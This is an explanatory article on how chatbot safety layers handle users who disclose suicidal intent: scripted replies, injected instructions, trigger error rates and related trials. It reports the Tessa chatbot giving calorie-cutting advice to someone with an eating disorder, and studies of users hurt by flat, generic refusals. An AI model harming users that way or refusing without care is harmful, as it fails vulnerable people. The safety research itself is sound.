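# Scripted Replies and Injected Instructions as Safety Interventions in Language Model Conversations

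## How a safety layer can intervene in a conversation

Companies that offer chatbots often add a safety layer, which is software separate from the language model that monitors the conversation and intervenes at signs of danger. It can change what the model reads or what the user sees without changing the model itself. Operators use safety layers against many harms, but a user who discloses suicidal intent poses a particular problem because they need a good answer, whereas a request for a weapon recipe can simply be refused.

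A safety layer can intervene in two main ways. In a scripted replacement, it discards the model's reply and shows text that people wrote in advance. With an injected instruction, it adds guidance to the model's input and lets the model write the reply. The steps between a user pressing send and words appearing on the screen help explain what each method can and cannot control.

### One turn of a chat

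The application around the model assembles one long text and passes it to the model. The text begins with the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the system message on its own site partly for guidance on sensitive conversations. The message history comes next, containing everything the user and the model have written so far, and the user's new message comes last.

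Labels identify who wrote each message in a conversation. In OpenAI's scheme, "developer" messages come from the company that built the application, "user" messages from the person typing, and "assistant" messages from the model. Developer messages take priority over user messages. This ordering is the core of the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a developer's instructions override conflicting ones from users, documents or tools. Models should follow this rule but may not always do so.

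The model keeps no memory between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the application normally resends the full history with every request, though a beta option now lets Anthropic's servers hold it for a short time. The earlier assistant messages don't have to come from the model. A developer can write them, or write the opening words of the next reply (called prefilling), and the model will continue as if the words were its own. This affects what happens after a safety layer replaces the model's reply with a script.

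The model then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, a system for checking replies as they appear, write the process as

$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the input, y<sub>t</sub> is the token at step t, and y<sub><t</sub> is the sequence of tokens before it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one and appends it to the input for the next step. The same input can therefore lead to different replies.

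Most chat products start showing a reply before the model has finished writing it. By default, OpenAI's servers finish the whole output before sending it, but with streaming switched on they send each piece as soon as the model generates it. In an example from OpenAI's streaming guide, a joke about atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on.

Suppose a user has exchanged about sixty messages with a general-purpose assistant in one evening. The conversation began with a cover letter. The user later mentioned losing a job in the spring, a sister who lives nearby, and a call to a crisis line last month that ended after a long wait on hold. Then the user writes that they intend to kill themselves.

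### Where the safety layer can act

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists the stages at which NeMo Guardrails, the company's software library for building safety layers, can intervene. The library can check the user's input before the model runs, steer the dialogue, and check the model's output before it reaches the user. It also has checks for retrieved documents and for the tools a model uses. NVIDIA says input and output checks are the most common.

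Before generation, the safety layer can examine only the user's message and the conversation history. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input check can alter the message or reject it, which stops all further processing. This is also the natural time to inject an instruction, since the model has not yet written anything. But the layer cannot know what the model will write. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) argue in *HaloGuard 2.0* for checking both input and output, because a harmless request can drift into dangerous detail halfway through the answer, and only an output check can catch that. In the sixty messages, the danger lies in the user's own words, so an input check is enough to find it, though it would not find a bad answer to them.

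Yu and colleagues describe different schedules for checking a reply as the model generates it. A safety layer can check after every token or only once, at the end. Checking after every token allows the fastest reaction, but the checks are often based on incomplete sentences. A single check at the end covers the full reply but comes too late to stop anything the user has already read. Yu and colleagues' system checks at the end of each sentence. It holds the text in a hidden buffer and releases each sentence once it passes, while the model writes the next one.

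Even with a buffer, a reply can be cut off partway through. Redpanda, whose gateway software relays text between applications and models, says that when a check fails mid-stream, the user receives the operator's preset message in place of the blocked batch, and the stream ends. Earlier batches stay on the screen. In the example, the user might read two warm sentences about the lost job and then, abruptly, a notice in a different tone.

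After generation, the layer can judge the whole reply. When a developer requests OpenAI's moderation scores along with a reply, the scores arrive only once the full output exists. If the application has held the text back until then, the safety layer can still replace it with a script, or discard the draft and ask the model for another with guidance added. This delays the reply, by an amount that varies a good deal between designs.

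### The trigger, its hits and its false alarms

Every intervention starts with a trigger, the decision that a message or reply calls for one. That decision can come from a simple rule, such as a list of phrases, or from a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to be dangerous. Anthropic runs a classifier on conversations on its site to flag possible suicidal ideation and fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. When a classifier returns a probability, the operator picks a threshold, and the trigger fires at or above it.

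A trigger's accuracy can be described by its hit rate, the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Yu and colleagues tested guard models on Safe-RLHF, a public collection of model replies with safety labels. GPT-5.5, used as a guard without further training, flagged 93.5% of the harmful replies within two sentences and 29.3% of the harmless ones at some point. For Llama Guard 4, a dedicated guard model, the figures were 78.2% and 12.3%. SentGuard did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, at 98.3% and 15.2%. That requires a classifier that is better at distinguishing harmful from harmless replies, because changing the threshold cannot improve both rates at once. These results cover harmful replies on many topics and do not carry over directly to messages from people in crisis.

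Because danger is rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves a user at risk, and that the trigger has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 7%. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are dangerous, and the trigger catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also fires in 6,993 of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is about 78 false alarms for every hit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but at any plausible rate, most people who receive the intervention are in no danger, so its effects on them matter too.

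*TherapyProbe* (2026), which examined mental health chatbots through simulated conversations, describes a pattern of missed crises called "indirect crisis blindness", in which the chatbot recognises "I want to kill myself" but misses "I wonder if anyone would notice if I disappeared". If the user in the example had written the second kind of sentence, the trigger might well not have fired, and whichever intervention the operator had prepared would not have been used.

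The same classifier can trigger a severe intervention or a mild one. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three options for customers: blocking the content, masking personal details, or only recording the detection. The right threshold for the classifier depends on how severe the intervention is.

### The interventions as functions

Let M be the model and x the user's message, with the conversation behind it. Without any intervention the user sees M(x). Scripted replacement turns this into

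$$\text{Replace}(x) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the trigger fires} \\ M(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where s is the fixed text. Amazon's service works this way. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, an input that fails a check produces a message the customer configured beforehand, and the service discards the model's inference. If the input passes and the output fails, the service overrides the output with preset text, or masks the sensitive information in it.

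An injected instruction leaves the model in play:

$$\text{Inject}(x) = \begin{cases} M(r + x) & \text{if the trigger fires} \\ M(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the added guidance, and the plus sign means only that the safety layer joins two texts. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal posts, gives an example of r. Its prompt tells the model that a post has been screened for suicide risk, gives the resulting risk level, and adds instructions that clinicians wrote for that level. For a crisis, the instructions tell the model to write a short reply that directs the user to human help, state its concern plainly and calmly, and give the 988 lifeline number. The model is also told not to mention the screening. These instructions are nearly a script, but the model still writes every sentence the user reads.

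The guidance in that prompt comes before the post. In a running chat, guidance can also come after the user's latest message, as Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes. The application appends a system message when it becomes relevant. The message carries the operator's authority, so it should take precedence over a conflicting request from the user. It stays in force for the rest of the conversation by default, but a beta setting lets it lapse when the user next writes. OpenAI's "instructions" field covers a single request, so the application has to resend any lasting guidance each time.

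Anthropic advises operators to phrase the addition as a fact about the situation, because Claude's training makes it resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even from the operator. It also warns them never to paste outside text, such as web pages, into a system message, since the model would treat that text as coming from the operator.

A milder option is to leave M(x) unchanged and show the user a separate notice with fixed text beside it. On Anthropic's site, this is a banner with links to helplines and a safety-planning tool. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, that the user can dismiss it, and that it will not appear again for about two hours. Anthropic says it would rather show the banner too often than miss someone. False alarms are less disruptive with a banner than with a scripted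 replacement, because a novelist whose dark chapter triggers the banner still gets help with the chapter.

### The same message under each intervention

Suppose the trigger fires on the message from the user with the cover letter, and the operator has chosen scripted replacement. The user sees a few lines of concern and a crisis line number, none of it written by the model. The operator knows the exact wording in advance, and clinicians or lawyers may have reviewed it. But the reply doesn't mention the job or the sister, and it recommends a crisis line, which the user already tried last month.

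After a scripted reply, the model resumes at the user's next message. If the user answers "I already called them", the model needs the script in its history, or the answer will refer to something it never received. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), which already used the term "safety layer", adds its canned reply to the history for this reason. The model then treats the script as its own earlier reply.

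If the operator has chosen an injected instruction, the model reads all sixty messages, the disclosure, and the guidance. The user sees a single reply in the same voice as the rest of the conversation, with no sign of the intervention. At best, the reply takes the failed call into account, suggests texting the crisis line instead, and asks whether the sister could come over. It might also put the number below four paragraphs of sympathy, or leave it out and return to the cover letter. If the operator uses only a separate notice, the model receives no added instruction, and a banner beside its reply shows the helplines whether the reply is good or bad.

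Once the trigger fires, replacement shows the user the scripted reply s with probability one, whatever the context. Injection adds an instruction r to the context x, and the model still writes the reply, sampling each token from p(· | r + x, y<sub><t</sub>). The instruction shifts the token probabilities, but everything in x also affects them, so the useful measure is adherence, the share of cases in which the model follows the instruction.

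A long conversation can make it harder for an injected instruction to work. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on suicide and self-harm without a system message. It responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The two sets of tests differ in more than length, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of length. It does suggest that a model that handles a disclosure well in the first message may handle it less well in the sixty-first, when an injected instruction would have to work.

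## Replacing the model's reply with scripted text

A scripted replacement works the same way at any point in a conversation because the model has no part in the reply once the trigger fires. The replacement takes only a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to trigger it and handling the conversation that continues afterward.

### The first safety layers

Xu and colleagues tested the basic design in 2020 on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They wanted to stop it from using offensive language and did not focus on replies to people who express an intention to harm themselves. Their results therefore show how well the mechanism works, but provide little evidence about how it affects someone in crisis.

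Their classifier checked each message from the user and each reply from the model. If it flagged either, the safety layer replaced the model's reply with a prepared one. One version always sent the same text, which began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for talking. The other version changed the subject by asking "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and proposing a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087. For example, when a test user said they made fun of old people, the bot suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan.

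Xu and colleagues compared this with a method they called "baked-in" safety, which trains the model to produce the prepared text itself. They ran the classifier over the training conversations, and wherever it flagged a message or the reply the model was meant to learn, they replaced that reply with the prepared text. The trained model doesn't need a classifier running beside it, which saves computing power, and someone who downloads the model can't simply remove the safety layer. But the model can still generate other replies, so the prepared text isn't guaranteed to appear.

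To compare the methods, the researchers used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. Each system produced the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. In a separate test, crowdworkers read pairs of ordinary conversations, one with plain BlenderBot and one with a modified version, and chose which bot they would rather talk to at length.

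| System | Acceptable replies under provocation | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Subject changed in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| With a safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With a topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| With a classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| With that classifier and the topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
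| Baked-in, same safety classifier | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in, best version | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Baked-in, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |

The same safety classifier did better outside the model, at 87.2%, than baked into it, at 75.6%. The layers also did little to reduce engagement. Of the systems in the table, only one lost to plain BlenderBot by a statistically significant margin. It used only the topic classifier, which steers away from subjects such as politics and medical advice. It changed the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, which might explain the loss. But a version that added the safety classifier changed the subject just as often and tied at 50%, and Xu and colleagues were not sure why. A baked-in model that used the fixed apology also lost, by 40% to 60%. Because most of the layers rarely activated during these conversations, the test mainly measures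 how a layer affects engagement for people who seldom trigger it.

Baked-in safety is also harder to adjust. An operator can change a separate classifier's threshold, but a baked-in model needs more training. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight of the apology in training from the lowest setting to the highest, the model went from answering 17.1% of Reddit threads with the apology to answering 83.4% with it. A classifier flagged 4.5% of the model's replies as offensive at the lowest setting and 0.4% at the highest.

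Facebook used baked-in training for BlenderBot 2 but gave its successor a separate classifier. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) attributes the change to the developers' evaluations, in which the classifier was safer and no less engaging. The bot had explicit checks for an intention to self-harm and for medical subjects such as covid, with prepared messages for those cases. A general classifier and a list of keywords covered everything else, and the bot changed the subject when they flagged a message or a reply. This left a serious gap, because if the self-harm check missed a disclosure of suicidal intent but the general classifier flagged it, the bot would have responded by proposing a random new topic.

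BlenderBot 3 also showed that a trigger can work much less well with real users than in testing. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, measured its safety classifier by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses unsafe messages or flags safe ones. The classifier scored between 80 and 94 on four public test sets but only 51.42 on conversations with real users. After the team retrained it on labelled examples from those conversations, it reached 98.44, though its score on one of the older sets fell from 86.21 to 78.71. The 51.42 somewhat understates how well the original classifier worked, because it had been running during those conversations and the unsafe replies left in the data were the ones it had already missed. Still, an operator who has tested a trigger only on messages written by paid workers has little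 idea how it will perform in public.

### Before, after or during generation

If the trigger fires on the user's message, the safety layer can send the script without running the model. In the example of the user who came for help with a cover letter, the model would never draft a reply to the disclosure, so the user would be shown neither harmful nor helpful text from it. Without a draft, the layer cannot check whether the model would have responded well.

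Some designs also end the conversation at this point. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a chatbot for adults waiting for eating disorder treatment. Its designers had to allow for the chatbot being unable to alert emergency services itself. When the prototype detects risk, it gives crisis contacts or ends the session. Ending the session avoids the problem of what the bot should say next, but a person at risk then has nobody to respond to them.

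Alternatively, the model can write a full reply, which the layer checks before the user sees any of it. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, works this way, and its team's *Output guardrails* (2024) explains why. Testers who deliberately attacked the system had found problems that the team did not think it could solve by rewriting the prompt. The team considered making a separate model call for each check, which would be easier to inspect but slower and more expensive. It also considered fine-tuning a model for the job. It chose a single call to GPT-4o, with all the checks in one prompt, because this tested well for accuracy and was faster and cheaper. The team accepted that one complicated prompt might be more likely to fail.

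The team also chose to show users the same message for every failure instead of naming the check that the answer had failed. A single message is easy to build and review, but it has to suit every cause. A message vague enough to cover both an inaccurate answer about tax and an answer to someone in despair will not much help the person in despair. The team was working to a deadline and acknowledged that the messages had received less design work than other parts of the service.

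*Output guardrails* singles out false alarms as the error to watch in live use, because they would stop the chatbot from answering legitimate questions. It treats misses as acceptable in a closed pilot. Anthropic, by contrast, would rather show its helpline banner too often than too rarely. Both positions make sense, because a false alarm leaves a GOV.UK user without an answer, while a Claude user only has to dismiss a box. The government's position would be harder to defend for a public chatbot to which people disclose suicidal thoughts.

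Checking the model's reply can also preserve a good answer. If the model responds to the disclosure with a careful message that mentions the sister and gives a number to text, a reply check can let that message through, whereas a check on the user's message would have replaced the reply with the script.

The last option is to cut the reply off while the user is reading it. The operator must then either leave or delete the words already on the screen. Leaving them produces the abrupt change of tone described earlier. If the operator deletes them, the user watches a sympathetic answer disappear and a helpline number take its place, which could easily look like a punishment for having spoken. The user may also have already read any dangerous detail in the deleted text. Buffering the reply before displaying it avoids this visible retraction but adds some delay.

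### Templates and notices

A script can be a template that fixes most of the wording and leaves slots for the parts that vary between users, usually the helpline and the language. The safety layer identifies the user's country, looks it up in a directory, inserts the contact and selects the right translation. Anthropic's banner uses a directory from ThroughLine, an organisation that verifies helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic's examples are the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada, the Samaritans in Britain and Life Link in Japan.

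With templates, reviewers only need to check nine translations and 170 country directory entries, rather than all 1,530 combinations of language and country. The language and country slots have to stay separate. A Portuguese speaker in Boston needs an American helpline described in Portuguese, and a system that guesses the country from the language would give them a number in Lisbon or São Paulo.

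Filling a slot with the user's own words is riskier. In 2023, Xu and colleagues returned to baked-in training and found that a model trained on one fixed sentence used it far too often, even in harmless conversations. The share of replies that an automatic rater scored as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. They then used templates that named the subject, such as "Talking about <entity> in this context seems to be a sensitive subject", with software picking the entity out of the last message. The share of good replies rose to 87.7%, and back to 90.4% once they also trained the model on harmless conversations in which the scripted sentence was the wrong reply. In the most hostile conversations, all three versions raised the share of safe replies from about 60% to over 99%, according to the team's own classifier. But with a slot, developers no longer fully control the wording. If the software picked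 "my sister" out of a suicidal message, the reply would say that talking about the user's sister seems to be a sensitive subject.

A separate notice avoids most of these problems by leaving the model's reply in place. But someone who talks about suicide for an hour could trigger the notice with every message, so Anthropic pauses for about two hours between banners. A user who makes a dark joke at nine and describes a plan at ten would therefore see no second banner, and any help would have to come from the model's reply or from the user remembering the first banner. Anthropic does keep its helpline directory open at a fixed address, and its help page advises people facing a long wait to try chat instead of the phone, call another line, or fill in the safety plan in the meantime. For the user who gave up on hold last month, that advice is more useful than the number alone, but they may never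 open the help page.

### What a script can guarantee

Unlike a generated reply, a scripted reply guarantees that the user sees wording someone has reviewed and that any phone number in it is the one the operator chose. A language model can get a digit wrong or leave the number out.

The guarantees hold only under certain conditions. The trigger has to fire, the software has to send the stored text unchanged, and nobody can have altered that text since the review. The number must also still work, and work where the user is. Let h be the trigger's hit rate and q the share of flagged users in danger for whom the contact is correct and usable. The chance that a user in danger gets a working contact from the safety layer is

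$$P = h \times q$$

If the hit rate is 90%, as assumed earlier, and the contacts are right for 95% of those users, P is 0.855. About one user in seven gets no working contact from the layer, even though the script always appears when called.

### How replacement goes wrong

When the trigger misses a message, the user receives the same reply they would have received without a safety layer. One of Xu and colleagues' testers asked BlenderBot whether it had a least favourite country. It answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and their best classifier flagged neither the question nor the answer. A user whose suicidal message was too indirect for the trigger would likewise receive the model's own reply. An operator who relies on scripts therefore still needs a model that responds well without them, which is why Anthropic uses its banner alongside model training and standing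 instructions.

False alarms cause a different kind of harm. A novelist who asks for help with a death scene gets a crisis message instead. If this happens repeatedly, the novelist may start to avoid the words that trigger the message. A person in real distress could learn the same habit, which would make their next disclosure harder to detect.

Even when a scripted reply is triggered correctly, it may not answer what the user said. This happened with Tessa, a chatbot that used prewritten messages to lead women at risk of eating disorders through a programme on body image. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, one replied that they hated their appearance, their family didn't like them and they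 had no friends. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa congratulated her on remembering a time when she felt confident.

Experts had written those lines, which read well on their own but failed because the writers had expected a different answer from the user. Chan and colleagues replaced most of the general praise with neutral statements. They also used software that classified a comment as positive, negative or unsure and picked a prewritten reply to match. After many such changes, they reviewed 26,305 lines of comments from March 2020 onwards and found only a few errors, which they considered minor based on their own judgement rather than a fixed standard. The work took no more than about 60 hours of reading over six months, plus meetings and the time to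 make the changes. It could be done this quickly because each bad reply came from a particular line that somebody could rewrite.

A crisis script is less likely to praise the wrong thing because it serves only one purpose, but it can still fail through repetition. If the user with the cover letter stays at risk, each new message may trigger the same paragraph, word for word. Operators can write several versions, as Xu and colleagues suggested in 2020, or limit how often the script appears. Rewording "please call this number" will not help much, though, if the user has said why they don't want to call.

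The contact details in a script can also be wrong. *Suicide prevention and depression apps' suicide risk assessment and management* (Martinengo, Van Galen and colleagues, 2019) examined 69 apps and found that six gave a crisis number that was wrong or did not exist. Two of those six had been downloaded more than a million times each. In 49 of the apps, the emergency information applied only to one or several countries. Most of the apps were not chatbots, and the survey is several years old, but a chatbot's script needs the same upkeep. A correct number can also go out of date. Chan and colleagues referred women who already showed signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. NEDA decided in 2023 to close that helpline after more than 20 years, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting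 advice* (2023). Any script that still gave the number after that would have sent people to a closed helpline. A directory that someone checks regularly is a better source for the contact slot than a number typed into the script.

### The turn after the script

When the user with the cover letter answers the scripted message with "I already called them", the model's next reply depends on what the developer has put in the conversation history.

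If the script is in the history, as in Xu and colleagues' design, the model can tell that "them" means the crisis line. It can ask what happened on the call or suggest another way to reach someone. But nothing in the history explains why the tone changed, so the model may continue in the script's flat, official voice when the user needs it to return to the earlier one.

If the script is missing, the model receives a statement of suicidal intent followed directly by "I already called them". It may take "them" to mean the sister or the former employer. It may also recommend the crisis line as though for the first time, just after the user has said they tried it.

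Leaving the rejected draft in the history is worse because the model then continues from words the user never saw. If the layer rejected the draft as harmful, the harm can carry forward into later replies. Anthropic notes that a model tries to stay consistent with the earlier replies in its history, which makes it harder to change direction. Some developers might prefer to delete the user's flagged message as well. That can make sense for abuse, but if the user has disclosed suicidal intent, the model could then return to the cover letter as if nothing had happened.

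The safest rule is that the conversation history should match what the user saw on the screen. If a reply was cut off midway, the history should contain the part the user read and the notice that followed. The application should also tell the model when a banner has appeared, because otherwise the model cannot interpret a question like "Why did you show me that?"

The trigger also needs a rule for the turn after the script. A classifier that reads only the latest message will probably not flag "I already called them", so the model will answer, but it could also miss "I've decided, thanks for everything", which looks harmless without the message before it. A classifier that reads the whole conversation still has the original disclosure in its input and may fire again, so a user who explains why the script didn't help gets the same script in reply.

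### When someone adds generated text to a scripted system

Tessa became widely known in 2023, after Chan and colleagues' study. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder, asked it how it supported people with such disorders, and it gave her tips on losing weight. Maxwell said she was told that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots. Less than a week earlier, it had announced plans to replace its helpline staff with Tessa (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that closing the helpline and using Tessa were separate decisions.

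The researchers built a version of Tessa that could only send prewritten messages. But Cass, the company that ran Tessa, upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told reporters that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michigan Public reports both accounts but doesn't settle which is right. Either way, NEDA was promoting a system whose replies its experts had not reviewed.

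At least some of Tessa's bad advice appears to have been scripted rather than generated. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over a bag of chips. Rauws said those lines were scripted and did not come from generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, said her team had not written them. If both are right, someone else added a script that the original experts never saw.

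*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* goes further and argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used a proprietary algorithm to judge the tone of users' comments. It cites the reply about "great qualities" to the user who hated their appearance. This is weak evidence, because the reply was a standard line and Chan and colleagues introduced the tone algorithm as one of the remedies for it. An algorithm that chooses between reviewed messages can choose badly, but it can't produce a calorie target that no one has written, as the feature Cass added could.

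After the review, an operator can keep trusting scripted replies only if the contract and the software both prevent the supplier from adding new text, or a new way of producing text, without the reviewers' approval. The operator also needs a record of who wrote each line and when. With such a record, NEDA and Cass could have quickly settled their argument about the snacks.

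## How people respond to scripted safety messages

A scripted message can be accurate, reviewed and up to date and still not help the person who reads it. Helping could mean that people are satisfied with the message, keep disclosing what is wrong, or go on to use help such as a helpline, a therapist or a friend. These outcomes may not occur together. The user with the cover letter might resent the script but still text the crisis line, or might find it kind but not seek help.

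### How people rate refusals

A scripted replacement looks much like a refusal to the user, because it doesn't answer what they wrote. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal across two studies, one about things a model can't do and one about things its policies forbid. Participants found a brief refusal with no reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

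Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment, in which 480 people in the United States gave 3,840 ratings. Each participant read a neutral request, such as one for classic jokes, along with a motive to imagine. The jokes might be for a light-hearted coffee-table book, or for reworking into something offensive. The participant then saw one of five replies that GPT-4o had written in advance:

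- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial help, meaning general information without usable detail
- a full answer

Participants rated flat refusals lowest. Compared with a full answer, partial help lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between, with explained refusals rated slightly higher, especially on transparency. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected.

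These ratings aren't enough to decide what a chatbot should say, since participants liked the full answer best even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague, with no acknowledgment that anything had been withheld. That may be fine for jokes, but someone in crisis who asks about an overdose and gets a vague answer may ask again. Nobody in the experiment was in crisis or sixty messages into a conversation. The safest lesson for someone writing a crisis script is that a reason and an offer of something useful will probably annoy people less than a bare refusal.

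### What people in distress report

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Its definition of a refusal includes replies that redirect the user, so it covers most crisis scripts. Several users described the change of voice as a loss, and one said he felt he was losing a friend. Another felt shame, as though she had done something wrong.

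Generic referrals also bothered these users. One felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, which he already knew he could do. Another avoided the 988 lifeline recommended in the script because she feared a police visit and because it had checked her location on an earlier call. The user who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which he thought had made the advice easier to accept.

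Not everyone interviewed preferred gentle wording. The woman who felt shame had come to prefer hard refusals because she could recognise them. Soft refusals mixed stock phrases into the voice she relied on, which made it harder for her to tell what was going on. Another user heard hard refusals as a message from the company. Both wanted wording that attributed the limit to the system and didn't suggest the user had misbehaved. The first user gave the example of the companion app Replika, which apologises that it is still learning how to talk about a topic.

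The professionals mostly supported referral. They knew it could hurt users, and one said that giving only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them", but they thought a model's own attempt at crisis support was too unpredictable. In the survey, which used a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals gave example refusals an average rating of 4.07 and users gave them 3.64. Both averages are close to neutral. Tang and colleagues drew the examples from mostly negative news stories and Reddit posts, so the survey can't show how often refusals do harm.

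*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt scripted refusal can itself hurt someone in severe distress by leaving them alone just after they have opened up. It also argues that this might raise the risk of physical harm. The interviews make the first claim believable, but the second is a hypothesis. Testing it would require following people after the message and comparing them with similar people who received a different one.

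### Whether people keep talking

The outcome with the least evidence is whether people keep confiding in a chatbot after a scripted safety message. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to use the model again, and flat refusals scored badly. But a rating given after one exchange is weak evidence of whether someone would tell a chatbot about a suicide plan the following night.

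The interviews suggest how a script could discourage people from talking. After a man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, a chatbot told him to see a doctor, and he began to wonder what the company would do with his information. Another user moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal. Either reaction could prevent the first chatbot's safety layer from responding to that user later.

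Human care carries the same risk. A psychologist told Tang and colleagues that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client often becomes upset and decides to tell her nothing more. She can try to repair the relationship in later sessions, but a script that ends the conversation, or repeats itself when the user objects, allows no such repair. This is the best reason to take users' dislike of a message seriously, even if the message leads some people to get help.

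### The Koko trial

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether extra automated text could get more people to use crisis services. The trial ran on Koko, an anonymous app where mostly young users posted about stressful situations and helped each other see them differently.

Koko's software randomly assigned 39,450 people to two groups as they signed up in August and September 2017. A classifier screened posts for people who might be in serious danger from themselves or someone else, and human moderators decided the uncertain cases. This process flagged 1,580 users, who became the trial's participants. On a separate labelled sample, the classifier detected 64% of the true cases and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others, so the trial may leave out many people whose distress was harder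 to spot.

All 1,580 participants saw a list of crisis services chosen for their country and their problem. The 805 people in the control group then went back to the app. The 775 in the treatment group first had to say how likely they were to use the services. Only about a fifth chose "very likely", and they then went back to the app too. The rest saw a menu of reasons for not getting in touch. The most common choices were "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%). Tapping a reason opened a short reply. For example, people worried about the police read that lifelines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

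Five hours later, the app sent a message asking whether people had tried any of the services. Of the 652 who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, against 39.8% of the control group. That is a relative increase of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 46%, or one extra person using help for every 11 who were assigned to the added text. Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having used help gives 20.5% against 16.1%, or one extra person in 23. (Those percentages imply a relative increase of 27%, though the paper prints 20%.)

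The result is encouraging but uncertain. Nearly 59% of the sample never answered, and those people were slightly more likely to be at high risk. The outcome is self-reported, and people the app had just urged to be honest about seeking help might have felt some pressure to say they had done it. Robert Morris, one of the researchers, co-founded Koko. Jaroszewski's statistical analysis plan (2018) is dated nearly eleven months after recruitment ended, so it isn't evidence that the team settled its analysis before the data came in.

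The trial also can't show whether a list of helplines is better than nothing, because both groups saw the list and one group also got questions and answers. The comparison is still useful to an operator, who will probably have to show a crisis number anyway and needs to know what else to show with it.

### A second trial with a different result

In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Visitors can take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

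The researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting a helpline to a control group or a treatment group. Everyone picked a reason for not making contact, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. The control group then read general advice, while the treatment group read a message written for the reason they had picked, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The last screen offered two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

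Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the treatment group pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference well within chance. The tailored message made people say they were more likely to call later (an average of 2.78 out of 5, compared with 2.55), and they were slightly more satisfied.

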